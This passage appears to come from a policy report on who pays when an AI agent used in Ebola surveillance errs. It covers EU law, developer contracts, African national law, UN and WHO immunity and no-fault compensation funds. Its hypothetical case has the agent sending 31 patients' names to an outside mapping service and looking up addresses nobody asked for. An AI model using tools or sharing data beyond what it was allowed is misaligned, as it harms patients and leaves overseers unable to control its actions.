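Even the family of the dead contact might face a dispute over what counts as a product. The directive excludes information, so a developer could argue that the harm came from a false statement in a report. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice decided that a newspaper wasn't a defective product merely because its health column had wrongly told a reader to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours instead of minutes. That reasoning might protect a developer whose model only drafted a misleading summary. It applies much less well to an agent that deleted a database entry, because the directive recognises that software can cause damage through its execution.

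The patients whose names were leaked could seek compensation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers distress as well as financial loss. The Court of Justice has held that the distress need not reach any minimum level of seriousness, but patients must prove that they suffered it. An organisation can avoid paying if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event. The regulation may apply to an integrator established in the EU that handles data for a ministry elsewhere, which could give patients in Africa a European defendant.

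The product directive would be of little use to them. It covers products supplied on the EU market, and a court would normally apply the law of the place where the damage happened.

### The AI Liability Directive that the EU withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive for people who sue over an AI system under ordinary fault-based rules. It would have lightened the requirements of proof, let courts order AI providers to produce evidence, and created a presumption of causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. The official notice of withdrawal followed on 6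 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

Supporters of the proposed AI liability directive wanted to cover claims that product liability leaves out, including claims against organisations that use AI carelessly. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page on the proposal's history, records that the committee for the internal market and consumers considered the proposal premature and unnecessary.

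The proposal would have helped only a little in our case. Its court orders for evidence applied only to high-risk AI, and most surveillance tools aren't high-risk under EU law. Its presumption would have linked the defendant's fault to the AI system's output, but the traders' main difficulty is getting compensation for lost income at all, which the Commission had left to national law.

### Compensation for emergency closures

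Governments often close businesses during epidemics, and courts are reluctant to make them pay for every closure that later proves unnecessary. If officials acted lawfully and reasonably on what they knew, a claim based on fault usually fails. The traders would have to show that the ministry made an unreasonable decision or failed to review it.

Some legal systems also compensate people for lawful measures that burden them unfairly, but these claims are rarely easy to win. In March 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a claim by the owner of a hotel and restaurant that had closed under COVID-19 restrictions in 2020. The court held that the infection law provided no compensation for such closures, and that it was up to parliament to create any wider relief. French administrative law is more open to such claims in principle. The state can owe compensation without fault if a measure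 taken in the public interest causes damage that is abnormally serious and confined to a few people. Closing one market affects fewer people than a national lockdown does, but ten days' lost income may not be serious enough to qualify.

Article 43 of the IHR also bears on the border closure. A state that significantly interferes with international traffic beyond what WHO has recommended must base its measures on scientific evidence and give WHO its reasons. A neighbouring government could ask for consultations about the closed post, but a truck driver couldn't use the treaty to claim lost wages.

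A ministry can also pay without being sued. In our case it would owe each trader $60, far less than either side would spend on a lawyer.

### What the developers' contracts leave to the customer

In their standard contracts, developers limit what customers can recover from them and make customers responsible for much of what happens. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and doesn't promise that the output is accurate. The customer must evaluate whether the output suits its use and whether a person should review it.

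The contract limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses and lost data. If the ministry had paid $1,500 a month, it could recover at most $18,000 of the $20,000 it spent. If it had used donated credits and paid no fees, a literal reading would set the limit at zero. The limit applies only as far as the law allows, and California law, which governs the contract for most customers outside Europe, doesn't let companies exempt themselves from liability for fraud or wilful injury.

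The contract doesn't bind the traders or patients, who never agreed to it, but it affects who ultimately pays them. Anthropic promises to defend customers against claims that their paid use infringes someone's intellectual property, but not against claims over wrong output or leaked names. The customer must defend Anthropic against claims related to the data the customer put in, and pay any resulting judgment. If one of the 31 patients sued Anthropic, the company could therefore ask the ministry to pay. The 12-month limit doesn't apply to this promise. The promise excludes claims that arise from Anthropic's own breach of contract, violation of law or deliberate misconduct, so the outcome would depend on why the agent sent the names.

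Under these terms, a single arbitrator in San Francisco would hear a dispute in English, unless the customer is in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. A ministry in Kinshasa could spend more on the arbitration alone than it stood to recover.

Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which the company updated in November, specifically covers agents. It makes customers responsible for the actions that OpenAI's agentic features take and the content they share on the customer's behalf, and requires customers to set limits and provide supervision suited to the possible consequences. OpenAI accepts no responsibility for what happens to data in an outside application that a customer connects, unless OpenAI owns the application. These provisions closely fit the mapping-service leak. A ministry could still object that it never authorised the disclosure, and that supervision is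 difficult when an agent acts within seconds.

The terms are worst for customers who get a model early. OpenAI offers preview and test versions without warranties and excludes them from any promise to cover a customer's legal costs. A ministry that pressed for early access to a frontier model and got it would probably be accepting these terms.

In the May 2025 edition of its main services agreement, OpenAI also limited liability to 12 months' payments, with exceptions that included gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Customers had to cover claims arising from their own content and from applications they built on the model, so a small integrator could have been responsible for a large claim. A new edition took effect in January 2026 with the same exceptions, according to ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' terms.

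These are all standard terms, and a government can ask for better ones. It has less bargaining power during an epidemic, but a company that wants to announce its help may not want the public to read that it refused all responsibility. In our case, the integrator may also hold the account with the developer. The ministry would then have no contract with the developer and would have to recover its losses from the integrator, which might have little money.

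### Would the American PREP Act cover surveillance software?

In the United States, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the health secretary issue a declaration that protects those who make, distribute, administer or use certain emergency products, called "covered countermeasures", from lawsuits, except in cases of wilful misconduct. The protection extends to claims for business interruption as well as death and injury.

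The Act probably doesn't cover surveillance software. It covers drugs, biological products, medical devices and certain masks, generally only if the FDA has approved or authorised them or they are in approved testing. Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. An agent that uses a patient's symptoms to assess whether she is likely to have Ebola might meet that definition. One that sorts news or merges database entries is less likely to, and in 2016 Congress excluded much administrative health software from the definition of a device. Even software that counts as a device would need the right FDA status and a declaration that covers it.

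A developer could argue that software for organising contact tracing should count as a device because contact tracing helps prevent disease. That stretches the definition a long way, since the same argument would also cover a clerk's spreadsheet of contacts.

The Act bars claims under American federal and state law. It could matter if the patients sued a developer in California, but a court in Kinshasa or Kampala wouldn't have to apply it. If Congress extended this immunity to surveillance software, the traders could no longer sue in American courts over their lost income, and they would get nothing for it from the Act's compensation fund, which pays only for deaths and serious physical injuries.

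### Claims in the DRC and Uganda

No court in either country is known to have decided a case about AI surveillance, so any account of how a court would rule is a prediction. Under the law as written, the traders might do better in the DRC and the patients in Uganda.

Article 258 of Book III of the Congolese civil code, which comes from Belgian law, requires anyone whose fault causes damage to another person to repair it. The provision contains no rule like the one in *Weller*, so lost income can count as damage if it is certain and results directly from the fault. The traders would still have to prove that the ministry was careless.

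Claimants might not have to prove fault if they rely on Article 260, which makes people responsible for things in their custody. Belgian courts long interpreted the matching rule in the Belgian code as making the custodian of a defective thing liable without fault. It is uncertain whether Congolese judges would treat an AI agent as a "thing" in the ministry's custody, especially if it runs on a developer's servers abroad.

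The traders could also seek compensation under Article 155 of the Congolese constitution. It lets the Council of State, the highest administrative court, compensate people for exceptional damage caused by a measure that the authorities took or ordered, if no other court has jurisdiction. The court decides on grounds of fairness, considering public and private interests. The traders would have to argue that losing ten days' income because of a computer error is exceptional. Even if they won, they might not get paid, since creditors generally can't seize the state's property.

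Uganda's Government Proceedings Act makes the government liable for its employees' civil wrongs much as a private employer would be. Ugandan courts give weight to English precedents, so *Weller* would probably count against the traders. They could instead rely on the constitution, which entitles people to just and fair treatment in administrative decisions and allows courts to award compensation for violations of rights. Closing a market for ten days without checking the report might be unfair, but a judge would allow the ministry wide discretion during an Ebola scare.

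Uganda's Data Protection and Privacy Act gives the patients a more direct claim. They can ask a court for compensation if they suffer damage or distress because an organisation broke the Act. The organisation has a defence if it took reasonable care to comply, for instance by restricting the agent's outside connections.

Neither country seems to have detailed rules like the EU's on disclosure and presumed defects in software. A claimant in Bunia or Kampala would therefore have to get evidence about the model from a foreign company, perhaps with the help of an American court.

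### Who should bear the loss

The case for making the developer pay is that it has seen the model's test results, can correct a fault for every customer at once, and can spread the cost of accidents across its sales. EU lawmakers describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to apportion the risks of modern technological production fairly. According to Johnson, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said in Geneva that people trust medicines, cars and aircraft because of their safety standards. Liability gives companies a financial reason to meet such standards, though Türk was not discussing compensation.

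The developer, however, doesn't know that two Congolese villages have similar names, and it doesn't decide to close markets. Full liability might also make it unwilling to help. Suppose it donates $20,000 in credits and faces a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. Its expected liability is $10,000, which raises the cost of the gift by half. Because nobody can estimate that chance well for an untested use, an insurer may refuse to cover it. The developer might then offer only a drafting tool, or nothing. Those who favour waiting could reasonably welcome this for agents, since a company that refuses liability for an agent may have little trust in it. But the company might just be wary of foreign courts, and people could lose a useful tool.

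The ministry has better local knowledge, and it chooses the task, the permissions and the response. It can also prevent some losses cheaply. If a reported cluster has a 5% chance of being false and a false one would cost traders $12,000, the expected loss is $600, so a $2 phone call to the village is worth making. This is a strong reason to hold the ministry liable for closures.

Putting every loss on the ministry would weaken the developer's reason to fix faults, and a poor country could have to pay for defects in a rich company's product. Jhalak Kakkar, a digital policy expert in Delhi, asked the Geneva meeting about economic value going to places far from the communities AI affects most. She was discussing environmental harm, but her concern applies equally to liability.

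Making the ministry liable could also leave it too cautious about accepting AI or not cautious enough. A ministry with careful lawyers might reject even a drafting tool, while one that expects no lawsuits might accept anything. In our case, few traders would sue over $60. Liability does little to make officials cautious if hardly anybody can afford to claim, so the rule would have to come with an easy way to complain and get compensated.

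Shared liability seems better than either extreme. The traders and patients could claim from the ministry, which they can identify, and the ministry could then recover part of the money from the companies. The ministry should bear the full cost of a closure it ordered without checks. The integrator should pay for a leak through a connection it had no reason to leave open, and the developer for a fault it knew about and kept quiet. If several of them contributed to the harm, they would divide the cost.

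The main drawback of sharing liability is that the ministry, the developer and the integrator would argue about their shares, and without good logs they might argue for years. They can reduce this risk by agreeing on the shares before anyone switches the system on. The developer could accept liability up to a fixed limit of, say, $250,000, whether the ministry pays for the model or uses free credits. That would be far more than a year's fees for a small project, but an insurer might cover it because the amount is known. The integrator should have insurance too, because a small firm's promise to pay is worth little if the claim bankrupts it.

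## What remedy exists when the UN or WHO deploys the system

In the false cluster case, the traders and patients could at least take the ministry to court. If WHO had run the agent, they could sue it almost nowhere without its consent, because international organisations have immunity from legal process. A treaty obliges WHO to offer another way of settling private disputes, but WHO decides what to offer, and injured people can't force it to offer anything.

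### The false cluster with WHO in charge

Suppose the ministry gives WHO's country office access to the case database, and the office runs the agent under its own contracts with the developer and the integrator. The agent makes the same mistakes, but this time WHO reports the cluster and the ministry closes the market in response.

The traders can still sue the ministry, since it ordered the closure. Their claim is weaker than before, because a court will more readily forgive officials who trusted WHO than officials who trusted their own untested software. The patients lose more, because WHO's agent leaked their names and their strongest claim against the ministry is that it handed over their records without proper conditions.

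The ministry can't sue WHO for its $20,000 and may have to pay WHO's costs. Under WHO's usual technical assistance agreements, the host government handles claims from third parties and bears the expense, unless both sides agree that WHO's staff were grossly negligent or committed deliberate misconduct.

The companies that supply the agent have no immunity, so claims against them are about as strong as before. People whose names the agent leaked would have no tribunal for a claim against WHO, although the suppliers could take it to arbitration over an unpaid bill, because UN bodies normally accept arbitration in commercial contracts.

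### Immunity and the duty that comes with it

Article 105 of the UN Charter gives the UN the immunities "necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes". A court could read this as granting immunity only where the UN needs it. Section 2 of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations goes further, protecting the UN from "every form of legal process" unless it has expressly waived its immunity in the particular case. UNA-UK's *UN immunity* (2013), a briefing from a British association that supports the UN, notes that courts have relied on both provisions.

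In return, Section 29 requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for disputes of a private law character. These normally include claims over contracts, damaged property and injuries, such as those from a road accident. The section doesn't specify a tribunal, a deadline or an amount of compensation.

WHO is a specialised agency, a body with its own members and budget that works with the UN, and is covered by a separate 1947 convention. A United Nations document from the negotiations records that the General Assembly regarded the UN's immunities as generally the maximum for such agencies. The agencies received nearly the same protection as the UN. Section 4 of the convention repeats the UN's immunity, and Section 31 repeats its duty to settle private disputes.

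WHO could waive its immunity for the traders, but it has no duty to. The convention requires an agency to waive immunity only for its officials, and only when the immunity would impede justice and waiving it wouldn't harm the agency's interests. Even after a waiver, a court couldn't seize WHO's property, so the traders might win and still depend on WHO to pay.

A government that thinks WHO has neglected its duty can have the dispute referred to the International Court of Justice for an opinion that both sides must accept. Individuals can't do this, so the traders would have to persuade the ministry that closed their market to take up their case.

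### Whose mistake was it in law?

In 2011 the International Law Commission, a group of experts that drafts legal rules for the UN, finished a set of articles on the responsibility of international organisations. They aren't a treaty, but courts consult them. Under the articles, an organisation is responsible for what its organs and agents do in carrying out its functions, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

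An "agent" here means a person or entity that the organisation has charged with one of its functions. No court seems to have decided whether software could be one. A judge would more naturally treat an AI agent as a tool of the staff who ran it. WHO would be responsible either way, even if nobody had told the AI agent to look up addresses.

Under the articles, if the ministry places its data clerks at WHO's disposal, their work counts as WHO's where WHO has effective control over it. The closure of the market still counts as the state's act, because the ministry ordered it.

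This matters because a state is much easier to sue than the UN or WHO. In 2013 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands held the Dutch state responsible for the deaths of three men whom Dutch peacekeepers had sent out of their compound at Srebrenica in 1995, even though the peacekeepers were serving under the UN. Other families from Srebrenica sued the UN itself and failed, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the UN's immunity. Evidence that the ministry could have checked the agent's work would therefore help the traders more than evidence that WHO was careless.

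### Cholera in Haiti

Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010, ten months after an earthquake killed more than 220,000 people. The country had been free of the disease for almost a century. The suspected source was a base of UN peacekeepers from Nepal, where cholera had recently broken out. By early 2019 about 820,000 people in Haiti had fallen ill and almost 10,000 had died.

The UN's experts accepted the explanation in stages. In 2011 the Secretary-General's panel blamed contaminated river water and poor sanitation, and found no group or individual at fault. In 2013 its members named the base as the most likely source but called the outbreak an accident.

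The Institute for Justice & Democracy in Haiti, an American organisation, filed claims with the UN in November 2011 on behalf of 5,000 victims. It accused the UN of failing to screen the soldiers for cholera and to give the base adequate sanitation. It asked for water and sewage systems, compensation and a public apology. The UN's top lawyer replied in February 2013 that the claims were "not receivable" under Section 29 because they would involve a review of political and policy matters. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a standing claims commission, but UNA-UK reports that the UN had never set one up there or in any other mission.

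The victims then sued in New York. In *Georges v. United Nations*, their lawyers argued that the UN's immunity depended on it offering a way to settle claims, as Section 29 requires, and that it had refused to do so. A judge dismissed the case in January 2015. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2016, holding that only an express waiver removes immunity under Section 2 and that a breach of Section 29 isn't an express waiver. In a second lawsuit, victims argued that the UN had waived its immunity through earlier promises to accept liability for harm by peacekeepers. They also lost, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in 2019.

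On 1 December 2016 Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, told Haitians, "We are profoundly sorry for our role," but he did not accept legal liability. The UN wanted to raise $400 million over two years, partly to fight cholera and partly for what HaitiLibre, a Haitian news site, described as material assistance to the people hurt most by the disease.

Governments gave very little. A few months later Ban's successor, António Guterres, wrote that the UN had received about 2% of the target, according to the Jamaica Observer (2017). That included about $7 million that Canada and Japan gave outside the UN's fund. HaitiLibre reported a plan to transfer $40 million to Haiti. The UN asked governments to give up their shares of money left over from the peacekeeping mission, which probably explains why Belize, Grenada and Palau each gave $79.

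The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) shows that the fund had received $21.9 million in contributions by the end of 2025, about 5.5% of the target. Almost half came from USAID. The fund received no contributions in 2025 and ended the year with a balance of 56 cents.

The $21.9 million went to UN agencies for treatment, prevention and community projects. Divided among the families of the dead, it would have come to about $2,200 each. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *UN Haiti Cholera Response Multi-Partner Trust Fund 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists water points, latrines, youth centres and a solar-powered mill among the projects, which had reached 43 communities. Residents helped to choose the projects, which are useful but do not replace a dead parent's income. Cholera returned in October 2022 and had killed another 1,351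 people by the end of 2024.

The patients in the false-cluster case have a better argument under the 1947 convention than the Haitians had under Section 29. Sending names to an outside service is like a road accident in that no policy required it. The traders' claim is easier to dismiss as a challenge to policy, since deciding when to warn a government is central to WHO's work. But WHO would make the first decision on both claims, and it holds the logs that would show what the agent did.

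### Lead poisoning in Kosovo

After the 1999 war, the UN governed Kosovo and housed about 600 displaced Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian people in camps near a lead smelter, some for more than ten years. In 2004 WHO urged the authorities to move the children and pregnant women away because of the lead in their blood. Residents later claimed compensation, but the UN refused in 2011, saying their claims amounted to a review of how it had governed.

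The camp residents could also complain to the Human Rights Advisory Panel, a group of three independent experts that the mission had set up in 2006 under pressure from the Council of Europe. By 2013 the panel had closed 257 of its 527 cases and found violations in 88, according to UNA-UK. In February 2016 it found that the mission had violated the rights of 138 camp residents, including their right to life, and recommended that the UN acknowledge this and take steps towards compensating them.

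The panel could only advise. In 2017 the UN expressed regret and announced a voluntary trust fund that would pay for community projects but not compensate individuals. Donors gave the fund almost nothing for years.

The mission had said in earlier cases that the General Assembly's rules allowed it to pay only for material damage or physical harm. The main rules are in resolution 52/247, from 1998, which limits claims against peacekeeping operations. People normally have six months to claim from when the loss happened or when they discovered it. For injury, illness or death, the UN compensates economic losses such as medical bills, lost earnings and burial costs, up to $50,000 per person and in line with local standards. It pays nothing for pain or moral anguish.

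If a peacekeeping mission had run the agent, the traders would probably get nothing, because these rules cover lost earnings only when they result from injury, illness or death. The patients would get nothing for their distress. The family of a contact whom the agent dropped from the list might qualify if they found out in time to claim. The resolution doesn't apply to WHO, which has no known public scale of payments for people harmed by its operations.

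### Suing in an American court after *Jam v. IFC*

In 2019 the US Supreme Court narrowed the immunity of some international organisations. Fishermen and farmers from Gujarat, India, had sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies, over damage from a coal-fired power station it had helped to finance. The IFC relied on a 1945 US law that gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments.

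Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but the United States now allows people to sue them over commercial activities with a sufficient connection to the country. In *Jam v. IFC*, the Supreme Court held that the immunity the 1945 law gives international organisations is now limited in the same way. The villagers still lost, because the lower courts then decided that their claim was based on conduct in India.

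The ruling doesn't apply to the UN. The Supreme Court noted that an organisation's own treaty can give it wider protection, and the United States is a party to the 1946 convention, which has no exception for commercial activity.

WHO is more exposed to claims in American courts because the United States never joined the 1947 convention. In 2022 an appeals court in Washington let Cuban doctors pursue a claim against the Pan American Health Organization, which serves as WHO's regional office for the Americas. The doctors alleged that it charged a fee to pass money for their work from Brazil to Cuba, which the court treated as commercial activity. The American departure from WHO may also matter, since the 1945 law covers organisations in which the United States participates. No court seems to have decided how the departure affects WHO's immunity.

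The traders could argue that WHO engaged in a commercial activity when it cleaned the database, because companies sell data cleaning. But they would also need to base their claim on what WHO did in the United States, and running the model on a server in California probably wouldn't be enough.

### What immunity protects

Immunity also protects people who need honest warnings. In April 2003 WHO advised travellers to avoid Toronto because of the respiratory disease SARS, and Canadian officials objected strongly. If local businesses could have sued, WHO might have waited for more evidence while the virus spread. Without immunity, a government that wanted to hide an outbreak could do more damage by getting a friendly court to forbid WHO to publish case numbers, or to freeze the account that pays for fuel and protective clothing.

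WHO also works in nearly every country, and it couldn't adapt one alert to almost 200 systems of liability law. Damages would come out of its members' contributions, so a large award in one country might reduce the help available in another. In Haiti, paying $50,000 for each death would have cost about $500 million.

These are good reasons to keep disputes away from national courts, but they don't justify leaving people without a remedy. *The third-party liability of international organisations*, a Leiden University dissertation, calls immunity essential to these organisations' independence. It argues that a systematic set of alternative remedies would strengthen both their immunity and their legitimacy.

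In 1965, under pressure from the Belgian government, the UN agreed to pay Belgium $1.5 million for harm that UN troops in the Congo had done to Belgian nationals. The UN could examine the claims and settle them as a group without requiring a commander to appear before a local judge. WHO could similarly let an independent panel decide claims over a surveillance system, with a limit on payments and no power to stop an alert.

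### How the COVAX programme pays for injuries

People can receive no-fault compensation without proving who was careless. COVAX, which supplied COVID-19 vaccines, set up the first international programme of this kind. WHO led COVAX with CEPI, UNICEF and Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries.

WHO had used its immunity differently during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Gyurko, Uberti and Macleod (2026), in *Covid-19 Vaccine No Fault Compensation Schemes*, explain that passing vaccines to countries through WHO shielded manufacturers from claims. Governments could accept the arrangement only if they trusted WHO to compensate injured people. The briefing, which the drug industry's international federation funded, endorses an earlier argument that the UN's conduct in Haiti destroyed that trust. A developer that donated a model through WHO would be asking governments to trust a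 similar arrangement.

By the time of COVID-19, manufacturers wanted governments to cover their liability, and poorer countries couldn't afford the risk. Gavi's *The COVAX No Fault Compensation Programme* (2021) presents the programme as the solution. It covers 92 lower-income economies and is backed by donor money and an insurance policy. WHO has also described a small levy on each dose. European Pharmaceutical Review's *$150 million made available for COVID-19 vaccine adverse event compensation scheme* puts the available funds at $150 million.

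Compensation is available if a COVAX vaccine or its administration caused permanent impairment or death. According to WHO's *COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program*, applicants pay no fee but must send evidence from a registered health worker. A claims company, ESIS, appoints a panel of nurses to assess the application, and nurses and doctors hear appeals.

The payment is the country's annual GDP per person, multiplied by 12 and then by a harm factor between 0.1 and 1.5. If GDP per person is $700, roughly the figure for the DRC, the payment ranges from $840 to $12,600. The programme adds $100 for each day in hospital, for up to 60 days. The formula takes account of local living costs, but people in poorer countries receive less for the same injury.

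Few people have claimed compensation under the programme. By 31 May 2024, after COVAX had delivered 1.75 billion doses, it had received 172 claims or enquiries, of which only 23 concerned a COVAX vaccine, or one for every 76 million doses. Serious injuries are rare, but Gyurko and colleagues found that newer schemes tend to receive fewer claims, probably because people haven't heard of them. A similar African Union scheme had received no applications by February 2024. In Jamaica, a member of that scheme, newspapers quoted the health minister as saying that compensation was available and, a week later, that it wasn't. Estonia, by contrast, advertised its new scheme, let people apply through the website that holds their health records, and received many claims.

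The total the COVAX programme has paid doesn't seem to be public. The University of Oxford's *COVAX (WHO) Covid Vaccine NFCS* notes that it isn't known whether the programme publishes an annual report with such figures. Applications close on 30 June 2027.

A no-fault scheme can still turn most people away. *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined the compensation fund under the American PREP Act. By June 2024 the fund had decided 3,483 claims and found 92 eligible. More than half of the decided claims failed because people had missed the one-year deadline. People know when they were vaccinated, but a woman whom an AI agent drops from a contact list doesn't know when that happened, so an AI scheme should count the time limit from the day the deployer tells her she was dropped.

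### WHO's advice on AI and compensation

WHO has recommended compensation for harm from AI in health care. In its 2021 guidance on AI for health, it raised the possibility of no-fault funds for people with medical injuries. Gavi reports that WHO also calls for compensation mechanisms for patients harmed by AI in its later guidance on large models.

A WHO survey in Europe found that only 8% of countries had liability standards for AI in health, according to Global Government Forum's *World Health Organization urges governments to clarify liability for AI in healthcare*. WHO's European office urges countries to clarify who is accountable. It would be reasonable to ask WHO to do the same for the systems it runs, particularly since people can't sue it for failing to.

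The advice concerns patients and medical injuries. Surveillance can hurt people who were never ill, including all 200 traders.

### Harms that a doctor cannot confirm

The COVAX programme relies on a medical examination to decide who qualifies and how much they get. A doctor cannot confirm that a business had no customers for ten days or that someone's name was leaked, so a compensation fund for AI surveillance would need other evidence, which for some losses would be easier to get than medical evidence. The table lists proposed terms for such a fund, with illustrative amounts.

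| Harm | Evidence | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Lost trade | The closure order and a list of stallholders made that day | $6 a day |
| A name sent to an outside service | The agent's log | $200 |
| Losing a home after a leak | A visit by an independent assessor | The cost of moving and repairs |
| Illness or death after the agent dropped a contact | The history of the contact list and a positive test | The COVAX formula |

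Lost income fits the model fairly well. Some people who never traded at the market would probably claim too, but strict checks might cost more than they saved. Paying 60 such people $60 each would cost the fund $3,600, while investigating all 260 claims at $25 each would cost $6,500.

A leak is also easy to prove if the log survives, and the fund could pay the 31 patients without waiting for them to apply. It would have to be discreet, because a visit from a compensation officer could reveal to neighbours who had been a patient. A flat payment would give something to people who suffered no consequences and too little to someone who lost her home, so the table has a separate line for loss of a home.

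Stigma is the hardest harm for a compensation fund to cover, because a patient who loses customers can rarely show that the leak was the cause. Paying everyone who felt shunned would turn the fund into general support for Ebola patients. They may well deserve that support, but it would need a much larger budget. A fund limited to AI errors could compensate patients for the leak itself but not for its social effects. WHO could also publicly correct the false report of a cluster, which might help the village more than a small payment.

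Nobody can show that a visit would have saved the dropped contact. The American fund deals with similar doubts by listing injuries that it presumes a product caused, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome after the swine flu vaccine. An AI fund could presume a link if the agent dropped a contact who then developed Ebola within the 21 days of follow-up. The fund would sometimes pay for deaths that a visit wouldn't have prevented.

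Somebody would still have to decide whether the system had made a mistake. If WHO alone made that decision, it could avoid payments by calling a false cluster a reasonable precaution. An independent administrator would therefore have to decide, and would need access to the logs to do so.

The cost of a single failure looks manageable. Compensating the traders and the 31 patients on these terms, and paying $8,400 for one death, would cost $26,600. If one deployment in 20 went this badly, each deployment would need to contribute $1,330 plus the cost of running the fund. But if all 20 used the same faulty version of a model, they might all fail in the same month and cost $532,000, so the fund would need insurance, as COVAX had.

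People who use the COVAX programme must choose between its payment and a lawsuit. Copying that rule for the smaller payments would be a mistake, because patients would lose their claims against the companies in exchange for $200, although the claims they gave up against WHO would be worth almost nothing. A better rule would subtract the payment from any damages they later won.

The money for compensation also has to be in place before the system starts. During the West African Ebola epidemic, American and Liberian officials discussed a fund for people injured in a vaccine trial in Liberia. Gyurko and colleagues report that the officials disagreed about who should pay, how much and for what, and that the trial ended before they had reached an agreement.
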